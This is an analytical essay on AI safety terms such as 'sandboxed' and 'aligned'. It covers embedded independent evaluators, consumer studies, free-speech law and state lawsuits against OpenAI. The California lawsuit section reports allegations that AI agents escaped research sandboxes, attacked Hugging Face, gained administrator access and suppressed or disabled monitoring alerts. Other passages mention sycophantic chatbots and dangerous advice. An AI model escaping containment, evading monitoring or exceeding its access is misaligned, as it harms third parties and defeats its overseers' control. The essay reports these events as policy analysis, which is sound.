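Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the material to outsiders and lets them report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace. METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report, a point Boero (2026) put in the headline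 of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16, and the terms are tighter. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI with limited access, and Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unflattering. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

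Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week assessment, starting in early December, of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. This is the assessment that bears most directly on product copy, because those tests are part of the evidence behind any claim that a model is "aligned". Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is taking no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

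METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of a certain kind. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz agrees, but is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to create it. Transluce says that its access is not employee-like. This approach calls for specific statements like that one, which is more informative than the word "embedded".

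Timing is also in dispute. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible if criminals could exploit the problem in the meantime, but much less so if the finding is that a model flatters its users. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives developers advance notice of security flaws that have a specific fix, and puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a different category.

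Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. So even people who prefer specifics to standards seem to need a standard for reporting those specifics, because otherwise nobody could compare different assessors' reports.

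### Who reads it all?

One objection is that few buyers will read the specifics. *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 21 Americans who use AI tools. Fifteen said they had consulted official documents about security or privacy, but 13 of them had only skimmed the documents, and the other two had asked an AI to summarize them. Fourteen chose a tool largely because it was popular, and ten of those took its popularity as a sign that it was secure and private. The sample is small, and most of the participants used AI every day. They were also describing their own habits, so they probably read less than they said.

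One participant felt better after looking at a privacy policy, despite getting bored and not understanding all of it. A long document can apparently reassure people the way a badge does.

The other objection is that companies choose what to disclose. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, where it put the central estimate just below two but considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement may well have been true, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. Although this example concerns research speed rather than a product,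 a company could just as easily describe a filter that misses 0.97% of attacks as missing "less than 1%".

The usual reply is that experts and journalists read the specifics on everyone else's behalf. The public knows about the 1.97 because METR read both versions and Brinsa read what METR wrote. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Very few customers could have reached that judgement from the report alone.

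Some of this information reaches ordinary users. Six of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed had looked at online forums, and three of those had also read articles. One avoided the chatbot Grok after reading how it used people's data. Researchers also score companies on their disclosures. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, scores the company's disclosures item by item, with a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out. Because the report scores disclosure, a company with poor practices could score well by describing them thoroughly.

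The reply is much weaker when the experts can't share what they read. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR did most of the work for this assessment before Anthropic announced employee-like access. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and say that there were redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). A statistician arguing for one end of that range would need the redacted evidence.

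Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused on December 4, saying the material could help other developers, but acknowledged that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by December 11. Redactions can be lighter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

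Experts also have limited time, and they spend it on famous companies. Nobody is likely to embed six evaluators in a firm that sells bookkeeping software. The most expert reader of its documentation might be one customer's security engineer, or a competitor looking for mistakes. But specifics can be useful even if hardly anyone reads them, because they are easier to prove false. If the company promises that its assistant "reads only the files you upload", an engineer who sees it open any other file has shown that the promise is false. If the company promises only that the assistant is "sandboxed", it can still dispute what the term means.

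Companies could also help people who won't read a long document by stating a few facts on the product page and linking to the rest. Cao and colleagues' interviewees generally wanted a short summary before choosing a tool and more detail afterwards, and all 20 who sketched a design included something fixed and visible, such as a label.

### What American free-speech law allows

Companies with the most to hide will tell buyers the least if disclosure is voluntary, so some supporters would make it compulsory. The First Amendment makes it easier for an American government to require companies to state facts than to ban them from using certain words, as is also true of sunscreen labels.

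*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the leading case on required disclosures, involved an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to disclose those possible costs in such advertisements. Under the ruling, a government can make sellers disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their own services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. A list of the websites a sandboxed program can contact would seem to qualify.

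The Court was stricter in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which concerned notices that California required pregnancy centres to give. Most of the centres opposed abortion. Licensed centres had to tell patients about abortions and other services that the state provided. This notice didn't describe the centres' own services, and abortion is a controversial subject. Unlicensed centres had to add a 29-word notice to their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages, which could have drowned out a short slogan. California also hadn't shown that the problem it wanted to solve existed. A regulator who required a statement beside "sandboxed" would be wise to keep it short and to collect evidence that the word misleads people.

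Among cases about banned words, the closest to "sandboxed" is *Ocheesee Creamery v. Putnam* (2017), which concerned skim milk. Removing the cream from milk also removes most of its vitamin A, and Florida let sellers use the name "skim milk" only if they put the vitamin back. A small creamery wanted to use the name without adding anything, and a federal appeals court sided with it. The court reasoned that Florida couldn't make an accurate name misleading merely by redefining it, and that the state could have required a label saying the milk lacked vitamin A. The ruling binds federal courts only in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, but a rule reserving "sandboxed" for products with a closed network could face the same objection.

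Even a disclosure rule could run into legal trouble over the word "aligned". California once required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that this probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express views on contentious subjects. A law that made an AI company explain whose values its assistant follows might fail for the same reason. A law that required the company to list the behaviours it had tested and the failure rate for each would be more likely to survive.

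## Do safety terms mislead people, and who is harmed?

There is very little evidence that "sandboxed" misleads people. Nobody appears to have published an experiment asking real buyers what they would expect from a product described as "sandboxed", "guardrailed" or "aligned". Researchers have tested similar language, including "trustworthy" AI, certification seals, warnings on chatbots and the names of driving systems. Some of it changes what people believe, but there is much less evidence that it changes what they do.

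### How a loose word could do harm

A loose safety term can hurt a buyer who relies on protection the product lacks. It can hurt a careful company that loses sales to a cheaper rival using the same term. It can also hurt outsiders who never dealt with either company.

The most obvious of these harms is misplaced reliance. For example, an accountant might read that an assistant is "fully sandboxed" and upload clients' accounts that would otherwise have stayed in the office, and a malicious program might then send them to a stranger. The school that reportedly relied on an Evolv scanner to detect knives suffered a physical version of the same harm.

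Several things have to happen before a buyer is harmed this way. Suppose a million people buy the assistant and 600,000 of them notice the word. Half of those think it means their files can't leave, and one in ten of that half uploads something they would otherwise have withheld, so 30,000 people take a risk because of the word. If attackers reach one customer in a hundred, 300 of those people lose their files. These numbers are invented, but they show that a misunderstanding could clearly be very common and still produce few victims. A survey of what people think a word means measures only one of these steps.

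The accountant's clients are outsiders who never saw the product page, so clearer wording would protect them only if the accountant read it and acted on it. An accountant has some reason to do so, because clients can leave or sue. A company whose badly contained agent breaks into a stranger's server has much less reason, and may never hear about the damage.

### When strong and weak products share a word

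The harm to careful companies is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose strong isolation costs 80 to supply and is worth 100 to the buyer, while weak isolation costs 20 and is worth 40. Sellers call both "sandboxed", and the two kinds are equally common. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most

½ × 100 + ½ × 40 = 70

The seller of strong isolation would lose 10 on every sale at that price, so it leaves the market. Buyers then realize that only weak isolation is left and pay no more than 40. A buyer and an honest seller could both have gained from a sale at 90, but the seller couldn't prove its isolation was strong.

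The economist George Akerlof made this argument about used cars in 1970. It is known as the "market for lemons", after the American slang for a bad car. The outcome depends on the share *s* of products that are strong. Buyers will pay up to 100*s* + 40(1 − *s*), which reaches 80 when *s* is two-thirds, so strong isolation can stay on the market only if at least two-thirds of the products have it.

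The example assumes that buyers know what each kind is worth and how common it is, and that they care only about the average result. In the example, buyers all have the same needs and pay the same price for anything "sandboxed". They can't learn a product's quality from experience or reputation, and sellers can't offer a convincing guarantee.

Some of these assumptions suit sandboxes better than cars, because a bad car breaks down, while a weak sandbox works as well as a strong one until somebody attacks it. It is much less realistic to assume that buyers know how many products are weak. But if buyers trusted the word "sandboxed" completely, they would buy the cheapest product described that way, and a seller of weak isolation could charge 60 and make a large profit. Sellers of strong isolation lose either way, because suspicious buyers won't pay enough for it and trusting buyers see no reason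 to pay extra.

Ordinary buyers may not end up worse off once prices have settled, because strong and weak isolation each create a gain of 20 for the buyer and seller to share. Buyers with greater needs lose more. Suppose strong isolation is worth 150 to a hospital that can't use weak isolation at all. The hospital will pay at most 75 for a product that could be either kind, so it buys nothing, and the gain of 70 from selling it strong isolation is lost. A certificate that the hospital trusted would be worthwhile if it added less than 70 to the cost of the sale.

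Outsiders can lose as well. If each weak sandbox causes them an average of 30 in damage, each sale produces an average net loss of 10, even though the buyer and seller both gain, by 20 in total.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how people choose in a market where bad AI systems are hidden among good ones. They gave 330 people 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and paid them extra for correct answers. People could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten were bad, depending on the group. A fresh set of ten appeared each time, so nobody could find a good system and stick with it.

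The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. A system picked at random from the ten would beat that if three were bad, when it would be right about 68% of the time, but not if six were bad (45%) or nine were bad (about 23%). People who saw only the systems' names used the AI less when more of the systems were bad, but they adjusted far too little. They used it too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common.

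Other groups also saw an accuracy label on each system. All the good systems and a third of the bad ones had high scores. The label helped people choose better systems but didn't change how often they used the AI. It added about 1.2 correct answers in every ten decisions when three systems were bad, and about 0.8 when six were. When nine were bad, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

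The label was much less informative in the worst market. When three of the ten systems were bad, eight had high scores, and seven of those eight were good. When nine were bad, four had high scores, and only one of those was good. Similarly, how much a buyer can infer from "sandboxed" depends on how many weak products carry the word.

Even complete information didn't fully solve the problem. One group could always identify the single good system among nine bad ones, yet handed over only 58% of its decisions. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish for control or lingering distrust could explain this.

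The experiment tested only the buyers' half of the lemons argument. Prices were fixed and the sellers were simulated, so no good seller could leave the market. It is still unknown whether loose safety terms are driving strong sandboxes off the real market, but the number of companies selling strong sandboxes in 2026 is a reason to doubt that this has happened yet.

Careful sellers also may not be able to count on customers to punish a rival they catch exaggerating. In the experiment in *AI-washing*, 401 Americans judged a fictional health insurer. They were no harsher on an insurer that falsely claimed to use AI than on one that truthfully claimed it, though they were harsher on one that falsely denied using AI than on one that truthfully denied it. But people may resent a false promise about their own files much more than a false boast about technology.

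### Names and adjectives

The best evidence that a product's name can mislead people comes from cars. *What's in a name?* describes a 2018 telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 American drivers. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) asked each driver about two of five driving systems, chosen at random. The drivers heard only the systems' names, without the brands or any other information. All five were Level 2 systems, which need constant supervision.

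IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For the other names, which included "Traffic Jam Assist" and "Super Cruise", the figure was 33% or lower. Six per cent thought they could safely nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

Tesla objected that the survey didn't represent Tesla owners or people who had used Autopilot, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Misconceptions about Tesla's Autopilot feature were found to be especially common*. This is a fair objection to using the 48% to estimate how many Tesla drivers are confused, but a weaker defence of the name, because people see advertisements before they own the car. A better objection is that many drivers had probably heard of Autopilot in the news, so some of the difference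 may come from Tesla's reputation rather than the name.

The survey also measured opinions rather than driving behavior. IIHS points to fatal crashes, including one in Florida in March 2019 in which Autopilot was on and the car hadn't detected the driver's hands on the wheel. But a crash report can't easily show whether the driver misunderstood the system or knew the rules and ignored them.

Replacing a bold name with a dull one might not help enough. Up to a third of drivers thought hands-off driving was safe even for systems with the other names. Explanations also have limits. In a second IIHS study, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes, and half first got a short introduction to its dashboard symbols. The introduction helped people notice when the car had stopped keeping itself in its lane, but many still couldn't say why it had stopped.

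"Trustworthy" seems to influence people much less than "Autopilot" does. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI" and attributed it to experts. Everyone then read three stories about AI that helped with route planning, parking and steering, which were identical except for the chosen word and related terms. People rated how much the AI was to blame when things went wrong and how confident they would feel using it, then answered general questions about whether they would accept the technology.

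Only two of the 13 outcomes differed. People who read "trustworthy" expected the technology to be easier to use and saw it as more benevolent. They didn't rate it as more capable, and they were no more willing to use it. Dorsch and Deroy had predicted the opposite effect on benevolence. Chance could also explain the two differences. If the wording had no effect, 13 independent tests at the usual significance threshold would produce two or more differences about 14% of the time.

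Everyone in the experiment read one of two reassuring adjectives, so it can't show whether either is more persuasive than no adjective. That comparison is more important for an AI company deciding whether to put "trustworthy" on its home page. "Sandboxed" might lead people to expect something as definite as hands-off driving, but "trustworthy" is vaguer.

### Seals and proofs

Experiments on certification seals have produced conflicting results. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, found that labels had a stronger effect on trust when the stakes were high, and eased worries about data more than about performance. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally made no difference to people's trust in an AI system, but did increase it among people who trusted the issuing organization.

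One possible explanation, which Fischer and colleagues discuss, is that a label works best when a product seems moderately trustworthy, and does little for a product people already trust or have rejected. A famous chatbot might therefore gain almost nothing from a label that would help an unknown start-up.

People also seem to care a lot about who issues a seal. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) found that the certifier mattered most to how trustworthy a system seemed, and that a company certifying itself had a negligible effect. For high-risk uses, people found product certificates more convincing than certificates for the company's management system.

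Participants in Wischnewski and colleagues' study most wanted the AI system to be verified, but they understood verification seals less than any other kind. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested whether formal verification would affect a financial decision. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has some property for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing can check only some inputs. For example, a proof could show that a robo-advisor (an automated investment adviser) never recommends a risky portfolio to a client who asks for a safe one.

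The researchers asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and choosing how much of it an adviser would invest. One group got a robo-advisor with no quality mark. Another got one with a certificate from TÜV, a well-known German testing organization, and a third got one with a formal proof. The last group got a certified human adviser.

| Robo-advisor | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
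|---|---|---|---|
| No quality mark | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Formal proof | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |

Neither trust nor the amount invested differed significantly between the three robo-advisors. The paper's title asks whether verification is "decisive for investment behavior", mainly because the median amount invested was higher with the proof. But amounts varied so widely within each group that a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

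The proof did make people more confident that they understood the robo-advisor, raising their average score from 2.95 to 3.30 out of 5. This is slightly worrying, because a proof that software respects a client's preferences doesn't explain how it picks investments. An AI company that advertised a "formally verified sandbox" might similarly make customers more confident that they understood the sandbox without helping them understand what it blocks.

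The certificate's description also included a disclaimer that the certificate did not ensure the robo-advisor worked correctly. Few sellers would print that under a badge, so a more typical badge might have impressed people more. The money was also imaginary, and people with real savings at risk might have read the description more carefully.

The investment's result mattered far more than the quality marks. The researchers told half the people that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. People rated the successful adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7 and the unsuccessful one's at 3.42, although the researchers had told them the market was partly responsible. If people judge sandboxes the same way, they will trust a weak one after it has run for a year without being attacked.

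### Warnings that change opinions

Publishing a product's weaknesses might not change what people do with it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Each of 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own life, such as a time they had excluded someone, with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified.

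The first group saw no label. The second saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, not human, which had no detectable effect. The third saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

Both explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. The effects were small, and the largest was a fall of 0.18 standard deviations in moral trust. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 57% of people who saw no label had more moral trust in the chatbot than the average person who saw the warning that caused this fall.

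None of the banners clearly changed how right people thought they were or whether they intended to apologize or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings can give a false sense of protection.

That conclusion is better supported for making amends than for people's belief that they were in the right. The longer warning reduced that belief by an estimated 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as much as it reduced the chatbot's perceived objectivity (0.11), but only the second result was statistically significant. The plausible range for the first ran from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02, so the warning may have slightly weakened the flattery's effect. For making amends, the range ruled out any improvement greater than 0.09.

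People's beliefs about a product might change independently of their behaviour for several reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning affects people's considered judgement of a chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood. None of the warning banners reduced that feeling. People may also accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. Or a warning may make them relax because they feel they understand the system.

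People may also use an assistant they distrust for practical reasons. Someone with a tax deadline tonight may upload the return despite doubting that the assistant is private, and an employee may have no alternative to the assistant the company bought. In both cases, a clearer product page would make the person better informed but wouldn't prevent any harm unless it also gave them a way to protect themselves, such as switching off the network.

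People's behaviour could also change without their stated beliefs changing. Tausch and colleagues speculate that a seal might influence people unconsciously, so that they invest more without reporting more trust. Their figures are too uncertain to support this, but the possibility is a good reason for researchers to observe what people do as well as ask what they think.

### What AI users want to know

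Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans about privacy and security, and the participants often wanted specific facts. Nine wanted to know who could access their data, and eight of those were thinking of unknown third parties. Five asked what a tool stores, trains on or infers about them. Four wanted independent evaluations, and one of them suggested combining government and private certification, modeled on organic food. Eight doubted that the information companies already provide was credible.

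Ten of them said they knew too little about the tools' practices to protect themselves effectively, and three had cut back or stopped using a tool. One of the three stopped signing in to ChatGPT after learning that people's chats had appeared in Google searches, which meant giving up personalized answers. Another person said they would compare the privacy of different tools before using one for legal work, if they could find the information.

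These interviews fit one part of the lemons argument, since some customers seem to want stronger protection and can't tell who sells it. They don't show that many customers would pay more for it. Seven people gave privacy or security as a reason for choosing a tool before the interviewers raised the subject, and seven mentioned price.

Cao and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that people who use ChatGPT for mental health support often wrongly assume it complies with HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records. The research also found that others mistakenly think deleting a chat removes whatever a model has already learned from it. People can believe these things without reading the word "private" on a product page, so a rule about that word would leave many of the mistakes uncorrected.

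### The missing experiments

Researchers could easily test whether the word "sandboxed" misleads people. They could take a real assistant with an open internet connection and randomly show people one of three versions of its product page. One would call the assistant "sandboxed", one would leave the word out, and one would add "The code it runs can contact any website." They would then ask whether a malicious program could send an uploaded file to a stranger. The correct answer is yes, so they could count the wrong answers for each version.

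A study with nearly 400 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 50% of those who saw the word "sandboxed" got the answer wrong, compared with 40% of those who didn't see it. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited more than that, with 700 per group. Measuring behaviour would be harder, but researchers could perhaps let people choose which of their own files to give the assistant.

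The researchers would also need to test people who actually buy AI agents. Most of the experiments described here used volunteers from online panels, who imagined a purchase or played a game for small sums. Many of those buyers are companies, and a company's security engineer might ignore the word "sandboxed" and ask for the network settings. If so, the word would do little harm in that market, even if it badly misled home users.

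"Guardrailed" would need a similar test with questions about particular safeguards, such as whether a person checks the assistant's answers. "Aligned" is harder to test, because researchers can't mark a response wrong until the company says whose values it means. Researchers could still ask people whose interests they expect the assistant to put first, and see how often their responses agree.

Harm to outsiders would be the hardest to study. Researchers would need incident records that include what the buyer believed about the product beforehand, and a firm that leaked its clients' account data has little reason to disclose that it never checked what "sandboxed" meant.

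## Can deception law reach vague safety promises? The state suits against OpenAI

Researchers can't force a company to hand over incident records, but a state attorney general can demand them and sue. At least nine states have sued OpenAI over safety, including Florida in June 2026 and California in November. They accuse the company of deceiving the public, and some of the statements they object to are far vaguer than Zoom's "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption". This makes the suits the best current test of whether existing law is enough. The states' claims are allegations except where OpenAI has confirmed them.

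### Florida and "safe by default"

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes statements that range from slogans to test results. OpenAI calls safety "core to our mission" and posted on LinkedIn that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Altman described GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". OpenAI also wrote that its ChatGPT agent beat humans "by a significant margin" on realistic data science tasks, and its advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm.

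Florida answers the promise about teenagers with details of how the product works. The free version doesn't check ages. Since September 2025, parents who link their account to their child's have had some controls, but they receive alerts only in "limited situations". Researchers from a campaign group posed as teenagers and typically got a brief warning followed by dangerous, personalized advice about drugs or dieting. Florida also describes several deaths, including that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

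Florida also alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for its GPT-4o model into one week to launch a day before Google released a rival. OpenAI's published safety framework called for extensive evaluation of high-risk systems.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, Florida cites a study in which about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events contained errors. The study tested several chatbots, and only on news, so it is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT can keep a farmer's records. Workado got into trouble for relying on tests of the wrong kind of text, and a court could hold Florida to the same standard. Another 31 paragraphs concern Altman's career and his honesty, mostly with directors, colleagues and business partners, but statements made in private board meetings can't mislead consumers.

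Only two of Florida's ten legal claims are mainly about deception. The others include negligence, defective design, failure to warn, and public nuisance, which means harming the health or safety of the community. Florida's lawyers apparently didn't want the whole case to depend on what "safe" means.

The state wants a court to bar OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them, and from collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. It also seeks damages and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not immediately comment.

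### Other states' suits over ChatGPT

At least eight states had sued OpenAI before California did, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Those states say that ChatGPT hurts children and deceives adults, and accuse it of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to harm themselves or others. Deception is the headline charge in the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. In October, OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve the model.

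These states also object that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate. Florida also calls ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language deceptive. If courts agree, deception law will cover how a chatbot talks as well as what its maker writes about it.

The simplest version of this argument, that people think they are talking to a human, may be hard to prove. Ibrahim and colleagues' "not human" banner had no detectable effect, perhaps because users already knew. More plausibly, users know ChatGPT is a machine but take its sympathetic replies as a sign that it is looking after their interests.

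### California and the research sandboxes

California's suit is about the environments in which OpenAI tests experimental models, which customers never see. In July 2026, AI agents in one of those tests escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI announced it on July 21, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

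California sued on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had repeatedly assured the public that such a thing wouldn't happen. By California's account, OpenAI said that it monitored its models robustly, that it tested them in "secure research environments, or sandboxes" strong enough to keep them from breaking out and doing real damage, and that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight.

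California sets these facts against the assurances:

- In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organizations' resources.
- OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with its models, although it includes them in the models it releases.
- OpenAI itself says that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.
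- OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- In another incident, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

Boone adds that, according to the state, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports a further allegation that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, its published plan for handling severe risks.

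The 80 figure is alarming but hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. It lost control in about 8% of them if it ran 1,000, but in only 0.0008% if it ran ten million. Even a low rate wouldn't excuse a company that had promised its sandboxes would prevent escapes, and one escape was enough to harm Hugging Face.

California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organizations lost, and to pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's main company. Together they could owe at most $50,000 in penalties if a court treated ten misleading statements as ten violations, but up to $5 billion if it counted a violation for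 each of a million Californians who read one.

Zoom, by comparison, paid the FTC nothing. California sued less than four months after OpenAI announced the attack, far sooner than the FTC acted against Zoom. State law can be faster and more threatening than the federal cases suggest, at least when the incident is widely reported.

### Which statements could be puffery

OpenAI's lawyers could argue that some of these statements are puffery, praise too vague to rely on. The table sorts the main statements by how precisely a court could check them. The last three are California's paraphrases, and OpenAI's exact words could matter a lot.

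| Statement | Kind | How good is the puffery defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" (Florida) | General assurance | Strong |
| "Team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" (Florida) | General assurance | Fairly strong |
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" (Florida) | General assurance with a factual part | Mixed |
| ChatGPT agent beats humans on data science tasks (Florida) | Measurable claim | Very weak |
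| OpenAI uses appropriate safeguards throughout development (California) | General assurance | Fairly strong |
| Sandboxes are strong enough to stop models from breaking out (California) | Measurable claim | Weak |
| Tests run under strict control and constant oversight (California) | Promise about conduct | Weak for "constant", better for "strict" |

A weak puffery defence doesn't mean the statement is false. The claim about data science is easy to check, and OpenAI may well have results that support it.

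A state can't test whether safety is "core" to a company's mission, so it has to find something the company did that contradicts the claim. Florida's best example is OpenAI's pledge to give 20% of its computing power to a team working on the risk that advanced AI might turn against people. Florida alleges that the team got 1–2%, mostly on the oldest hardware. A court could check those numbers, but companies sometimes break promises they meant to keep. Florida presents the pledge as background and doesn't list it among the statements it calls deceptive.

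The LinkedIn post about teenagers is harder to classify. The word "helps" makes the claim modest, since a seat belt helps keep people safe even though some people wearing one die in crashes. But "by default" suggests that the protection works without anyone setting it up, and parents have to set up the account link. OpenAI might reply that it meant how ChatGPT answers teenagers, which doesn't depend on a parent. Under the FTC's approach, a seller is liable if one of two reasonable meanings is false. Florida's definition of deception is very similar, and is also based on what would mislead a reasonable consumer.

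California's claim about sandboxes depends even more on wording. Suppose OpenAI had published one of these invented sentences:

1. "We test our models in sandboxes."
2. "We test our models in sandboxes designed to contain them."
3. "Our sandboxes prevent our models from reaching the outside world."

The first statement would have been true even on the day of the attack. KQED reports that, by OpenAI's account, the environment's only route to the internet was through an internal service that fetched software, which makes it a sandbox in the ordinary technical sense. The second could also be true, because a lock that a burglar picks was still designed to stop burglars. The third was false. California's paraphrase is closest to the third, so OpenAI has a strong reason to argue that its actual words were closer to the second.

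Even the second sentence implies that OpenAI had some reason to think the design would work. OpenAI can point out that the agents used a previously unknown flaw, which nobody could have listed in advance. California can reply that OpenAI was testing models it knew to be good at finding such flaws, with safeguards removed, and that agents had already been getting out for weeks. Any assurances OpenAI repeated after the first signs of escape would be the hardest to defend.

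The phrase "constant oversight" may be easier to challenge as deceptive than "secure". A court would need experts to decide how secure a sandbox should be, but it could read the logs to decide whether anyone was watching. A company would struggle to argue that its oversight was constant if it learned of a two-day attack from the victim.

California also has a narrower law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act), which requires large AI companies to follow their published safety frameworks and forbids misleading statements about whether they do. A regulator using it wouldn't have to show what an ordinary reader thought the framework meant. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of violating the law when it launched a new model. But the frameworks are about catastrophes, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50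 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, so it wouldn't cover a slogan about teenagers.

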